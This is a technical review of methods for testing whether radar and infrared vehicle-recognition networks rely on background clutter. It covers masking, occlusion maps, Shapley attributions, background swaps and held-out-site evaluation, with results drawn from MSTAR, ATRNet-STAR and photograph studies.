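Zeros cost more than noise in every network, by anything from 5 points to 44. They left ShuffleNetV2 at about 10%, which is roughly what it would score by giving every chip the same name. The ranking changes too. If the question is which of the six relies most on clutter, the answer is ShuffleNetV2 with zeros and ResNet18 with noise, while under noise ShuffleNetV2 is among the three least affected. What survives every fill is the weaker claim that all six use the clutter a good deal, as none lost less than 27 points. (Peng and colleagues trained these networks without random shifts or added noise, which probably made them more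 brittle than most.)

The evidence from photographs doesn't support a general rule that noise is the right fill. Jain and colleagues tried the average colour of the dataset, one random colour per picture, and a random colour for every pixel, and all three biased ResNet-50 much as black did. Blurring the masked region reduced the bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what a completely blurred picture showed, so blurring doesn't hide the evidence. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), there is no agreed best method of erasing part of an image, and inpainting (having another model fill the hole with something plausible) and blurring both depend heavily on their settings.

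With some models, the tester can avoid this choice. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each one into a token, and processes the tokens as a set, so the tester can leave out the tokens of the hidden region. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer's answers stayed spread almost evenly across the classes, and it mostly kept its original prediction. Convolutional networks such as AlexNet, ResNet and ConvNeXt need a complete rectangle of pixels, so regions can't be left out. Retraining them with half of the patches blacked out removed most of the bias, but it produces a different model, and results for that model may not hold for the one intended for the field.

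Sridhar and colleagues propose correcting the model's output without changing the model itself. They replace its raw output scores z on a masked image with Wz + b, choosing the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected answers agree as well as possible with the model's answers on intact images. For ten classes, this means fitting 110 numbers. On medical data, the correction often did as well as retraining. It needs only the output scores, so it suits a team that has bought a recognizer and can't look inside.

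Applying the repair to region masks can undermine the test. If the tester fits W and b on chips with the target hidden, the fitting rewards any correction that recovers the right vehicle from the remaining ground. This is a little retraining, and it would repair the loss that the test is supposed to measure. Fitting the correction on randomly placed holes, then applying it to chips with the target hidden, should reduce the problem. Nobody appears to have tried the method on radar chips.

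### Sliding a small square across the chip

Region masks need outlines. An occlusion map needs none, because the tester hides a small square, notes what happens to the score, and moves the square along. Belloni and colleagues extended the usual single-image version to whole groups of MSTAR chips:

1. Rotate and shift the chips so that every vehicle sits in the centre and faces right. (This step did use the SARbake outlines. The authors trained a separate network on chips aligned in this way, and it scored 98.5%.)
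2. Collect the test chips of one vehicle type.
3. Put a black square of 11 by 11 pixels in the top left corner of all of them.
4. Run the network and record the share that it still names correctly.
5. Write that share into the 5 by 5 pixels at the centre of the square's position on the map.
6. Move the square 5 pixels and repeat until the map is full.

On a chip 128 pixels wide, the square has about 24 positions in each direction, so a map takes nearly 600 passes over the group. Dark areas on the map are those the network relied on most.

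For several vehicles, the maps suggest that the network relies on the target. The darkest areas, where masking did the most harm, fall on the turret of the T72, the raised rear of the 2S1, and the cabin and blade of the D7. For the BRDM2 and BTR70, the vehicle is brighter than its surroundings, so hiding part of the vehicle did less harm than hiding part of the ground. Belloni and colleagues attribute this to background correlation. They also mapped a second network, trained without random shifts, which scored 95.1% and seemed to rely on the background for the 2S1 and ZIL131 as well. This suggests that shifting the training chips helps, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only one pair of networks.

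A bright background on such a map is much weaker evidence than a dark one, because covering a region can leave the score unchanged even if the network uses that region. Suppose a network can name a vehicle correctly from either the turret or the texture of the grass. Covering only the turret or only a patch of grass doesn't change the score, so the map is white everywhere. Belloni and colleagues give this redundancy as one explanation for the blank map of the ZIL131.

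The problem is worse for backgrounds than for vehicles. An 11-pixel square covers less than 1% of a 128-pixel chip, which is enough to hide a turret but not a texture that runs through the whole field. Shaya's controls suggest that MSTAR's class information is spread out this way. When Belloni and colleagues blacked out all of the clutter at once, the accuracy of the network trained on unaligned chips fell from 97% to 4% on the 2S1 howitzer, even though the darkest spot on the 2S1's map is on the vehicle. Someone who had only the map would have concluded that the network was looking at the howitzer.

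### Dividing the score among the regions

If cues can stand in for each other or work only together, then the effect of hiding a region depends on what else is visible. The Shapley value handles this by averaging over all the possibilities. Let N be the set of regions and v(S) the score when only the regions in S are visible. The share of region i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

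where the sum runs over every set S of regions that doesn't contain i. In words, start from an empty chip, reveal the regions in random order, and take the average gain at the moment when region i appears. With three regions the weight is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways in which it can come second.

Belloni and colleagues' totals include everything needed except the score for an empty, all-black chip. The model gives every such chip the same label, so that score equals one class's share of the test set, and 10% is a safe assumption.

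| When the region appears | Weight | Target | Clutter | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, on a black chip | 1/3 | 34 − 10 = 24 | 23 − 10 = 13 | 16 − 10 = 6 |
| Second, after one neighbour | 1/6 | 33 − 16 = 17 (after shadow) | 65 − 34 = 31 (after target) | 33 − 34 = −1 (after target) |
| Second, after the other | 1/6 | 65 − 23 = 42 (after clutter) | 27 − 16 = 11 (after shadow) | 27 − 23 = 4 (after clutter) |
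| Last, completing the chip | 1/3 | 98 − 27 = 71 | 98 − 33 = 65 | 98 − 65 = 33 |
| Shapley value | | 41.5 | 33.0 | 13.5 |

The three values add up to 88 percentage points, the difference between the assumed 10% and the 98% on whole chips. Clutter makes up 37.5% of that total.

The fill still affects the three values, and the formula shows how. If every partly masked chip lost the same number of points for looking odd, the loss would cancel out of all three. It doesn't cancel if one kind of hole looks odder than the rest, and blacking out the clutter changes most of the chip. Suppose the oddness of black surroundings takes 15 points off each of the three versions that have them. Clutter's 33 points would then be 10 too high, and target and shadow would each be 5 too low. The 15 is an invented figure, but the real error probably runs in the same direction.

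Li and colleagues applied this calculation to radar chips, with two changes. They define v as the network's raw score for the correct class, which still varies when accuracy is close to 100%. They fill masked regions with faint random noise instead of zero, because zero resembles the shadow and they wanted a fill that differed from all three regions. They then divide each region's value by the sum of the absolute values, so that networks with different score ranges can be compared.

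Across the eight networks that Li and colleagues tested, clutter's share ranged from 27% for AM-CNN to 50% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, with the two EfficientNets just above 30% and the two ResNets just below 40%. In four of the eight, clutter counted for more than the target. For A-ConvNet, the target's value was negative on the four vehicles that stood out least from the ground, so replacing the vehicle with noise raised the score for the correct answer. Li and colleagues also followed A-ConvNet through training and found that clutter's share rose at first, so differences between patches of grass were among the first things it learned.

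Peng and colleagues also computed these shares for three of the networks, using the same outlines but defining the score differently. The two groups' clutter shares are close for AM-CNN (27% and 28%) and MVGGNet (34% and 33%), but differ for A-ConvNet (36% and 24%). A ten-point gap between networks measured in different papers therefore means little. However, one group measured both AM-CNN and ConvNeXt-Tiny in the same way, and the gap between those two is large enough to take seriously.

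Papers that propose ways to reduce reliance on clutter now use these shares as a score. *IRASNet* (2024) does so with SHAP, a related method, and Peng and colleagues report that their training method cut the clutter's share from between 24% and 44% to below 10%. However, their method trains networks on chips with blanked and noisy clutter, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the mask. Their networks also lost less than 5 points on real ground from elsewhere, which is better evidence because that ground wasn't used in training.

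The same scores show which regions work together. On a black chip, target and clutter together add 65 − 34 − 23 + 10 = 18 points more than the sum of their separate contributions. With the shadow visible, they add 98 − 33 − 27 + 16 = 54 points more. The average is 36, compared with 16 for shadow and clutter and 11 for target and shadow. Li and colleagues, using raw scores, found that target and clutter formed the strongest pair in seven of their eight networks. One would expect this if the networks used the target-to-clutter ratio.

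Li and colleagues tested that cue by randomly rescaling the clutter. For each chip they drew a new target-to-clutter ratio at random between 11 and 14 decibels and multiplied the clutter pixels by 10 raised to the power (old ratio − new ratio)/20. If a chip starts at 17 decibels and draws 12, this brightens its clutter by a factor of 1.8. The clutter's influence on the networks fell but didn't vanish, so the ratio can be only part of what they took from the ground.

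Peng and colleagues dimmed or brightened the ground clutter in the test chips of six trained networks, which comes close to masking but leaves no hole in the image. Dimming the clutter by 3 decibels, to about 0.7 of its brightness, lowered the networks' accuracy by 24 to 63 points. Brightening it by the same amount lowered accuracy by 35 to 73 points. Brighter clutter can bury faint echoes from the vehicle, so the losses from brightening don't necessarily show that the networks relied on the background. Dimmer clutter leaves the vehicle easier to see, and dimming neither hides anything nor adds anything foreign to the image, so those losses are hard to explain unless these networks depended on how bright the ground was.

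## Swapping the background behind the same target

In a background swap, the tester cuts the vehicle and its shadow out of a test chip, places them on different ground, and checks whether the trained recognizer gives the same answer. This avoids the hole that masking leaves in the chip. Masking shows how well the recognizer works without the ground, while a swap can also show how it responds to ground associated with a different vehicle.

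A recognizer may fail on a composite chip because of the cutting and pasting rather than the new ground. To check for this, the tester needs a control, a second composite that places the same cut-out on ground from images of the vehicle's own class. If the recognizer fails on both, the pasting is the likely cause. Researchers working with photographs have had this control since 2020, but the two main radar experiments did not use it.

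### Making the pairs

For each test chip, the tester does the following:

1. Cut out the target and shadow with a pixel mask (for MSTAR, the SARbake outlines), leaving their pixel values unchanged.
2. Paste the cut-out onto ground from another test chip of the same vehicle type.
3. Paste it, in the same position, onto ground from a chip of a different type.
4. Paste it onto neutral ground, from a pool that played no part in training and has no link to any vehicle type.
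5. Run the recognizer on the intact chip and the three composites, and record both the name it gives and its score for the correct class.

All the backgrounds should come from the same sensor at the same depression angle, with the radar on the same side, so that the shadows of the bushes and the vehicle point the same way. In MSTAR, ground from images of the same vehicle class still contains a clue to the correct class, ground from another class contains a misleading clue, and neutral ground contains no clue.

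The chip that supplies the new background has its own vehicle in the middle, which has to be removed. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, had the same problem with objects in photographs. They took the largest rectangular strip outside the object's bounding box and repeated it until it filled the frame. They didn't fill the gap with a neural network because it might have learned that insects sit on flowers and painted an insect back in. A network trained on radar chips could likewise paint in the echoes of a vehicle. In an MSTAR chip, a vehicle 40 pixels across leaves a clean strip about 44 pixels wide on either side. Repeating the strip creates an artificial pattern, but if every composite has such a pattern, its effect should largely cancel out when composites are compared.

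Comparing the recognizer's answers for each vehicle on both backgrounds shows changes that the two overall accuracies can hide. Suppose that, of 200 vehicles, the recognizer names 30 correctly only on same-class ground and 10 correctly only on different-class ground. Accuracy falls by (30 − 10)/200, or 10 percentage points, but the ground changed whether the answer was correct for 40 vehicles, a fifth of the total. If the recognizer labels BTR70s "ZIL131" much more often on ZIL131 ground than on BTR70 ground, a clumsy seam between target and background is an unlikely explanation, because a seam doesn't indicate which vehicle the ground came from.

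Comparing scores for the correct class reveals background effects too small to change the predicted class. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) matches 4,050 photographed objects across different backgrounds and compares the probability that each of 72 classifiers gives to the correct class. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, also compare scores within matched pairs, and discard pairs with conspicuous editing marks. Discarding such pairs is sensible for radar too, though a person may not be able to see the marks in a grainy radar chip.

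### The gap between same-class and random-class backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues sorted photographs from ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images in each. They cut out the objects with an automatic outlining program and made several composite sets. In Mixed-Same, each object stands on a background from its own class, and in Mixed-Rand on a background from a class drawn at random. Their measure is

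BG-gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

Both sets have rough edges and faint remains of the old background, so the subtraction largely removes the effect of these flaws. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of one type of network, ResNet-50, after training on four sets of images. The last two columns are differences in percentage points.

| Training images | Original photographs | Same-class background | Random-class background | Loss from original to random | BG-gap |
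|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 19.9 | 6.0 |
| Nine classes, large set | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 20.7 | 14.3 |
| Nine classes, small set | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 32.4 | 20.2 |
| Small set with random-class backgrounds | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 1.7 | −0.2 |

The first two networks lost almost the same amount, about 20 points, when their objects moved to random backgrounds. Without the control, they would seem to rely on backgrounds equally. In fact the gap is more than twice as large for the second network, and most of the first network's loss occurred even when the new background was of the right class. The fourth network learned from images whose backgrounds had no link to the class, so a sound measure should give it a gap near zero, and this one does. (It also scored 13 points lower on the original photographs than the third network did, partly because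 the background is a useful clue there.)

More data of the same kind is unlikely to help. When Xiao and colleagues enlarged a training set sixteenfold, the gap hardly changed.

Two details matter when adapting the measure to vehicles. First, the randomly chosen background class matches the object's own class about one time in nine here, which makes the gap slightly too small. Xiao and colleagues also built a set in which the background always comes from a different class, and on it the second network scored 71.2%, or 18.7 points below its Mixed-Same score. Second, the gap is an average. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the model name the background's class instead. An opponent can choose where to park, so the effect of the background will be closer to that worst case than to the average.

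Recent work still uses these image sets, but not always the control. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) introduces a method for training image encoders on captioned pictures and tests how well they withstand a change of background. It measures the drop in accuracy from the original photographs to Mixed-Rand, which was 17.2 points for the new encoder, 18.1 for SigLIP, a standard encoder, and 18.7 for InfoNCE, and concludes that the new encoder is less sensitive to background. The BG-gaps, calculated from the same table, are 11.3, 11.1 and 12.1. SigLIP has the smallest gap, but its lead over the new encoder is only 0.2 points, or about eight images out of 4,050, so the two are effectively tied. The new encoder's advantage over SigLIP came from coping better with composites of any kind.

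### Clutter transfer on MSTAR

Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, call the swap clutter transfer. The MSTAR flights also recorded ground without vehicles, which they cut into 1,159 chips of 128 by 128 pixels and sorted into six types:

| Type of ground | Example | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Man-made isolated object | small building | 345 |
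| Natural isolated object | tree | 310 |
| Man-made edge or corner | road | 189 |
| Natural edge or corner | stream | 73 |
| Man-made even area | parking lot | 122 |
| Natural even area | grass field | 120 |

They selected the 175 most representative chips and divided them into a training pool and a test pool. Then they replaced the clutter around five vehicle types, pixel by pixel, with a random chip from the appropriate pool. The next table shows the accuracy of four networks in percent. Guessing would score about 20%. SMPL is a small early-style network, and Heiligers' CNN was designed by the Heiligers whose shadow and segmentation results appear above.

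| Network | Original training and test chips | Original training, swapped test | Swapped training and test | Swapped training and test, two backgrounds per training chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMPL | 98.1 | 38.6 | 91.5 | 96.0 |
| ResNet18 | 99.8 | 55.2 | 97.5 | 98.4 |
| A-ConvNet | 99.0 | 54.2 | 94.1 | 98.0 |
| Heiligers' CNN | 98.4 | 54.7 | 87.1 | 92.5 |

All four networks lost at least 43 percentage points when the background was swapped. In their text, Geng and colleagues give the scores after the swap as between 50% and 60%, and Shaya repeats that range, but SMPL's score of 38.6% is well below it.

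The networks trained on swapped chips recognized the same cut-outs on ground from a different pool, so the pasting can't have made the vehicles unrecognizable. But this doesn't prove that the original networks failed because of the ground, because the retrained ones had also learned to handle the seams. The seams may also have helped them. The SARbake outlines follow the correct vehicle's shape, so a visible seam traces a clean silhouette that no chip in the field would have, and the recovered scores could be too high.

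The type of background also complicates the result. Nearly four fifths of the 1,159 chips show an isolated object, an edge or a corner, and only about a tenth show something like MSTAR's own grass. If the selected 175 have a similar mix, many vehicles ended up beside a building or a tree, whose bright echoes could disturb even a network that didn't rely on the grass. Separate scores for each background type would help distinguish these effects. A large drop on other grass fields would suggest that the network had depended on the original patch, while a drop only on buildings would suggest that their echoes had disturbed it. An average over random backgrounds hides this difference, and *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) likewise warns, for a different kind of image model, that randomized backgrounds alone don't reveal every background bias.

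New ground also made the networks worse at recognizing that a vehicle is unfamiliar. Geng and colleagues left the M1 tank out of training. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the known vehicles, the network rejected 98.7% of the M1s. When the known vehicles were on new ground, accepting 95% of them required a threshold so loose that the network rejected only 20.6% of the M1s. The drop was smaller when they left out other combinations of vehicles.

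### A second swap, and a partial substitute for the control

Peng and colleagues' background swap, described in the previous section, used all ten MSTAR classes. Geng and colleagues tested two of the same networks. With scores rescaled so that chance is 0, as for the clutter-only controls, A-ConvNet scored 0.45 after the swap in Peng and colleagues' test and 0.43 in Geng and colleagues', while ResNet18 scored 0.35 and 0.44. These results agree well, given that the two groups used different ground and different numbers of classes, so they are less likely to be an accident of one group's image processing. Both experiments could still share a fault, such as the seam between the target and its new background.

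Peng and colleagues' three fills give a rough idea of how much the seam could matter, because the cut is the same each time. A-ConvNet lost 27.7 points with noise behind the vehicle and 47.6 with real ground. If the cut does equal harm in both cases, it accounts for at most 27.7 points, and the other 20 or so must come from the ground. The same calculation attributes between 6 and 31 points to the ground for four of the other networks. It gives no such estimate for ResNet18, which lost more with noise than with real ground. A same-class swap would measure the cut's effect directly, so the assumption of equal harm would not be needed.

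They also tracked the effect of the swap through the layers of each network. In the first layers, the features of an intact chip and its swapped version had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In ordinary networks, the similarity then fell layer by layer. Their training method counters this by penalizing differences between the features of a chip and those of its copy with blank or noisy clutter.

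The comparison with segmentation shows how a swap test can wrongly suggest that a model ignores the background. One ResNet18, trained on targets cut out with SARbake outlines, lost nothing after the swap because the outlines removed the new background and left exactly the same image as before. Another used outlines that an algorithm computed from the chip itself, and it lost 40.9 points because those outlines depended on the surroundings. When a recognizer includes a segmentation step, the tester should swap the background first and then let the system segment the composite.

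### Changing the brightness without changing the ground

Many researchers download MSTAR as ready-made display images instead of the raw radar data. Geng and colleagues noticed that, in these images at 30 degrees depression, the ground behind the BRDM2 carrier is much brighter than behind the 2S1 howitzer. A ResNet18 trained and tested on display images scored 97.2% on average. When they kept the same training images but tested on new, contrast-balanced images made from the raw data, the score fell to 65.3%. A network trained on balanced images scored 88.5%, with individual runs between 85.4% and 93.2%.

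Geng and colleagues plausibly conclude that the first network had learned to associate bright ground with the BRDM2. But contrast balancing changes the vehicle as well as the ground, so some of the 32-point loss may have occurred because the vehicles looked unfamiliar. The losses Peng and colleagues found when they dimmed the clutter are clearer evidence of reliance on the background, because dimming did not change the vehicle.

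Peng and colleagues' A-ConvNet lost 32 points when the clutter was 3 decibels dimmer, 51 when it was 3 decibels brighter, and 48 when the ground was entirely new. If a swap also shifts the brightness by a few decibels, that shift could therefore cause most of the loss, rather than the texture of the new terrain. Neither radar paper describes matching the brightness of the new ground to that of the old. The tester can do this by rescaling the new ground, with the formula that Li and colleagues used, until the composite has the original target-to-clutter ratio. The tester can then vary the ratio on the original ground to measure the effect of brightness alone.

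### Why a solid colour is a weak substitute

The simplest swap puts the vehicle on a single flat colour. *Background Invariant Classification on Infrared Imagery by Data Efficient Training* (Arif, Yong and Mahalanobis, 2022) tests this with synthetic infrared images of a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a truck. Each vehicle appears in 18 combinations of background and thermal signature (the pattern of heat over the vehicle), seen from 360 directions and six elevations, for a total of 116,640 images. A simple four-layer network scored 75.2% on the regular test set and 70.4% on random solid backgrounds; guessing would give 33%. The standard deviation over ten runs was nearly 6 points in both cases, so the size of the difference is uncertain. For three larger networks, accuracy fell by between almost nothing and 10 points.

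These networks still seem to have made considerable use of the background. For each vehicle, the regular test set contained three combinations that Arif and colleagues had kept out of training and checked by eye for resemblance to the training images. The 75.2% therefore already measures accuracy on unfamiliar backgrounds and heat patterns. When they trained the same simple network to match the internal activity of one that had seen only vehicles without backgrounds, it scored 91.7% on that test set. This suggests that attention to the surroundings was greatly reducing the ordinary network's accuracy even without solid-colour backgrounds.

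A flat-colour background can show whether a model needs the background, but not whether the wrong terrain would mislead it, because a flat colour has no texture, edges or other warm objects. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on photographs, the network trained on the large nine-class set scored 84.1% on objects against black and 75.6% against random real backgrounds, so black made the model look more robust than it was. In radar, black makes models look less robust than they are. It did more harm than real ground in all six of Peng and colleagues' networks, probably because it resembles shadow.

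The result also depends on how familiar the model is with empty backgrounds. Arif and colleagues trained one simple network on vehicles without backgrounds and then fine-tuned it on whole images. It scored 69.2% on the regular test set and 83.9% on solid colours, which they suggest is because of its earlier training. The higher score doesn't show that terrain no longer affects the network. If a tester has no suitable terrain, several neutral backgrounds are better than one. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses black, white and 1/f noise, a random pattern in which coarse variations are stronger than fine ones, as in natural scenes. Agreement across all three would at least show that the result doesn't depend on one particular background.

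### What pasting gets wrong

The same-class control removes the effect of faults that harm both composites equally, such as seams. *Amplitude SAR Imagery Splicing Localization* (2022) describes a method that locates pasted regions in radar images by extracting a kind of fingerprint, so composites can contain traces that a recognizer might also respond to. If seams are the problem, accuracy falls by about the same amount on same-class and different-class ground, so the gap stays small.

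Lost reflections produce a similar pattern, but one that varies with the vehicle and its angle to the radar. A tight mask cuts off the bright line where the pulse bounced between the ground and the vehicle's side. The loss should be greatest for flat-sided vehicles standing square to the radar, and it should shrink if the tester widens the mask by a few pixels. However, widening the mask also carries a rim of the old ground into the new chip. If accuracy on same-class ground stays level while accuracy on different-class ground rises, the recognizer is probably still getting the old clue from the rim.

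A pasted shadow keeps the length it had on flat ground, even when the new background has a slope or ditch there. The resulting errors should be concentrated on uneven terrain and rare on level fields. If the tester leaves the shadow out, the composite loses evidence of the vehicle's height, and accuracy falls on every kind of ground, including the vehicle's original background.

The control helps less with faults that are worse on one background than on the other. One such fault is a brightness mismatch, because ground from the same class usually has about the right brightness, while ground from another class may not. A swap that doesn't match brightness can therefore show a large gap even if the model responds only to brightness. Plotting accuracy against the mismatch in decibels would reveal this, since the errors would follow the mismatch more closely than the type of terrain.

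Speckle, the grain of a radar image, comes from interference between echoes of objects too small for the radar to separate. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) reports that speckle is weaker in computer-generated clutter than in measured clutter, and warns that a network may overfit to the clutter as a result. In *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026), a model trained on MSTAR chips with a different amount of artificial speckle behind each vehicle type relied heavily on that speckle. If a mismatch in speckle affects a recognizer, its accuracy would fall when the tester pastes in simulated ground or ground from another sensor, but not when the tester pastes in the same kind of terrain from the original sensor.

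In infrared, the corresponding fault is wrong thermal contrast. A vehicle filmed on a sunny afternoon is far too warm for a field filmed before dawn, and the reverse swap can make it almost vanish. Accuracy would then depend on the temperature difference between vehicle and ground, whatever the terrain. Solid-colour backgrounds can also produce the wrong contrast. Arif and colleagues subtract the vehicle's average value from every pixel, so a flat background near zero matches the vehicle's average brightness and hides much of its outline. A background far from zero makes the outline unusually sharp. Pairing vehicles only with ground filmed at a similar hour and in similar weather avoids the worst mismatches, and sorting the results by contrast shows whether any remain.

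## Testing at collection sites the model has never seen

To test at a held-out collection site, the tester runs a trained recognizer on unedited chips from a site that supplied no training chips, then compares its score there with its score at the training sites. Because the chips are unedited, the test avoids the faults of masking and swapping. But sites differ in much more than their ground, so a low score is hard to trace to a cause.

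### Why a random split fails

Chips of one parked vehicle taken from neighbouring directions show the same patch of ground, as do chips taken in different polarizations. A random split puts many of these near-duplicates in both the training and test sets, so a network can score well by memorizing the ground.

In ATRNet-STAR, almost every test chip has a counterpart in the training set that differs from it only in polarization. In the sandstone scene, Liu and colleagues imaged each of the 40 vehicle types from 12 directions, at four depression angles, in two radar bands and four polarizations. That makes 12 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 384 chips per type, or 15,360 in total, which matches the number of chips in the scene. Each chip therefore has three counterparts in the other polarizations. Since a random 70% of the chips go to training, the probability that all three of a test chip's counterparts miss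 the training set is about 0.3³, or 2.7%, so about 97% of test chips have at least one counterpart in training.

*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware, includes a formula for this leakage rate:

L = (test images with a near-duplicate in training) / (all test images).

Its makers grouped near-duplicates by comparing 64-bit fingerprints of the photographs. L was 0.75 for a random split and 0 when they kept each group on one side of the split. The 97% above is also a value of L, with the four polarizations as the group.

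Fingerprints are less dependable for radar chips, because the same bushes look different from another side. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) describes a similar problem among engineers who build vision systems for cars. One team had recorded the same location from different directions, so the images differed. Records of where and when the sensor flew are therefore a better basis for grouping chips than their appearance.

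### Splitting by site, flight and date

A split by flight keeps all the chips from one pass together, so different polarizations of the same view can't end up in both the training and test sets. The next pass may still cover the same vehicle in the same spot. A split by date adds changes in weather and soil moisture, but the vehicle may not have moved. A split by site guarantees that the model is tested on ground it didn't see in training.

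The procedure has six steps:

1. Record the site, date, flight and parking spot of every chip. If several chips come from one large radar image, record that image too.
2. Choose the test sites before training, and keep all their chips out, including unlabelled ones. The makers of *XuanJian-DINOSAR* (2026), a radar foundation model, check for overlap between source images even in unlabelled pre-training data. This is prudent, since a model can become familiar with a patch of ground without knowing which vehicle stood there.
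3. Reserve another site for validation, to decide when to stop training.
4. At the training sites, set aside chips from other days and, if possible, other parking spots. The score on these chips is the baseline for the comparison.
5. Use the same sensor, depression angles and viewing directions at every site.
6. Train the model, test it once, and report each site separately.

Skipping step 5 can ruin the comparison. When Shaya trained and tested networks at depression angles 15 degrees apart, with the ATRNet-STAR scenes mixed at random, accuracy averaged 57%. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on other chips from that angle. If the aircraft images the new site at an angle 15 degrees steeper, the change in angle alone could lower accuracy by about 30 points.

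Self-driving car researchers have had to correct their training and test splits in the same way. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review, describes work on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two large driving datasets whose training and test sets often cover the same places. When researchers separated the training and test locations, methods that draw road maps scored significantly lower, and some earlier conclusions about which designs worked best came into doubt.

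### Twenty wildlife cameras

An early demonstration used camera traps, automatic cameras that biologists fix in one place to photograph passing animals. The background hardly changes from one picture to the next, much as in MSTAR. For *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images covering 15 classes of animal from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest. They chose nine cameras at random for testing and one for validation, and trained on the other ten.

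To get a fair baseline at the ten training cameras, they also trained on even-numbered days and tested on odd-numbered ones. Splitting the data at a single date had introduced seasonal changes in vegetation and animals, which would have made the comparison less clear.

On whole images, the network's error rate was 19.1% at familiar cameras and 41.0% at new ones. On images cropped to the animal's bounding box, the rates were 8.1% and 19.6%. Cropping nearly halved the gap, from 21.9 points to 11.5, but the error rate at new cameras was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Differences in species mix probably don't explain the gap, because the mix was similar in the two test sets.

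Adding more training images from the same places only slightly improved accuracy on cropped animals at new cameras, which was 80.6% with a quarter of the images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Accuracy also stayed roughly level as the number of training cameras rose from two to ten. Beery and colleagues expected the gap between familiar and new cameras to narrow only with many more than ten training cameras. Their pictures are still used to test recognition in a new region, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

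### The scene change in ATRNet-STAR

Shaya made the same kind of comparison with radar, training ConvNeXt networks on the sandstone and bare soil scenes and testing them on the other three. The comparison used the same 80-pixel square as the controls on the standard split. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Input | Training scenes | All new scenes | Factory | City | Woodland |
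|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 96.8 | 22.8 | 23.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 |
| Clutter only | 75.6 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Target only | 94.7 | 30.8 | 32.5 | 30.2 | 23.9 |
| Mask position only | 6.9 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 9.0 |

Almost none of the class information in the clutter carried over to new scenes. A network that received only the position of the hole scored 5.2% there, so including the surrounding ground added less than two points. This fits the idea that clutter and class were linked through where each vehicle happened to be parked. Liu and colleagues moved the vehicles around in the city and factory to break that link, but they don't report doing so in the two scenes used for training.

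Whole chips scored 2.1 points higher than target-only chips on the training scenes, but on new scenes, removing the outer ground raised accuracy by 8 points. Shaya concludes that the background misleads the network on new scenes. That is plausible, but as with the background swaps, bright echoes from buildings could also lower accuracy, and whole chips contain more of them than target-only chips do.

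The outer ground accounts for only a small part of the failure. The whole-chip network's accuracy fell 74 points from the training scenes to the new ones, and the target-only network's still fell 64. SARATR-X showed the same pattern, scoring 16.8% on whole chips from new scenes and 26.1% on target-only chips.

### What could explain the other 64 points

The baseline may be too high, which would exaggerate the loss from changing sites. The scores on training scenes come from a tenth of the training chips, set aside for validation. If Shaya drew that tenth at random, nearly every chip in it had a closely related chip in training. The model would probably have scored below 94.7% on the same vehicles at new spots within the same sites. If so, changing sites lowers the score by less than 64 points. Liu and colleagues visited the factory several times, so training on images from one visit and testing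 on images from another might give a better baseline.

About two thirds of the square is ground outside a median vehicle's bounding box, so the "target-only" network could learn from the sandstone right beside each vehicle. Training a network on a ring of ground just inside the square's edge, then testing it on the new scenes, would show whether that ground helps identify vehicles and whether it still helps in those scenes.

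Buildings and trees at the new sites also change how the vehicles themselves appear, and the vehicles' shadows are less distinct there. Removing the outer ground gained 8.6 points in the factory and 8.0 in the city, but only 3.9 in the woodland. The woodland gain may be smaller because branches over the vehicle cause much of the trouble there, and a mask around the vehicle cannot remove them.

Viewing direction and radar band also changed, but probably mattered less. Liu and colleagues imaged the city in one band, at 5-degree steps around the vehicle, whereas the training scenes have both bands and 30-degree steps. Most city chips therefore show a vehicle from a direction between two training directions. The factory was imaged in the same bands and at the same steps as the training scenes, yet its score was only 1.7 points higher than the city's. A separate official test also suggests that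 the band is a minor factor, because a ConvNeXt trained in one band and tested in the other scored 88.4%.

The network trained on only two scenes, and 29 of the 40 vehicle types appeared only in the sandstone scene. It never saw those types on a second kind of ground, so it had little basis for learning which features belong to the vehicle rather than the ground. The wildlife results suggest that adding one or two more scenes wouldn't be enough.

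Shaya also chose the best training epoch by accuracy on the training scenes, which may favour a version of the model that fits those scenes closely. Beery and colleagues avoided this in their new-location test by choosing the model using images from a camera that supplied no training images.

### Ten networks on the same split

The dataset's makers ran their own baselines. The table gives accuracy in percent. MS-CVNet and LDSF use both the phase and the strength of the radar echo, and the other eight use only its strength.

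| Network | Standard split | Scene change | City | Factory | Woodland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDANet | 89.1 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 34.3 | 27.6 |
| LDSF | 88.2 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 26.3 |
| MS-CVNet | 80.9 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 25.6 | 20.2 |
| VGG16 | 88.8 | 21.6 | 22.7 | 20.5 | 6.8 |
| SARATR-X | 96.4 | 19.5 | 20.4 | 18.4 | 2.7 |
| ResNet34 | 91.7 | 18.0 | 18.9 | 16.8 | 5.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 96.0 | 16.5 | 17.9 | 14.4 | 4.2 |
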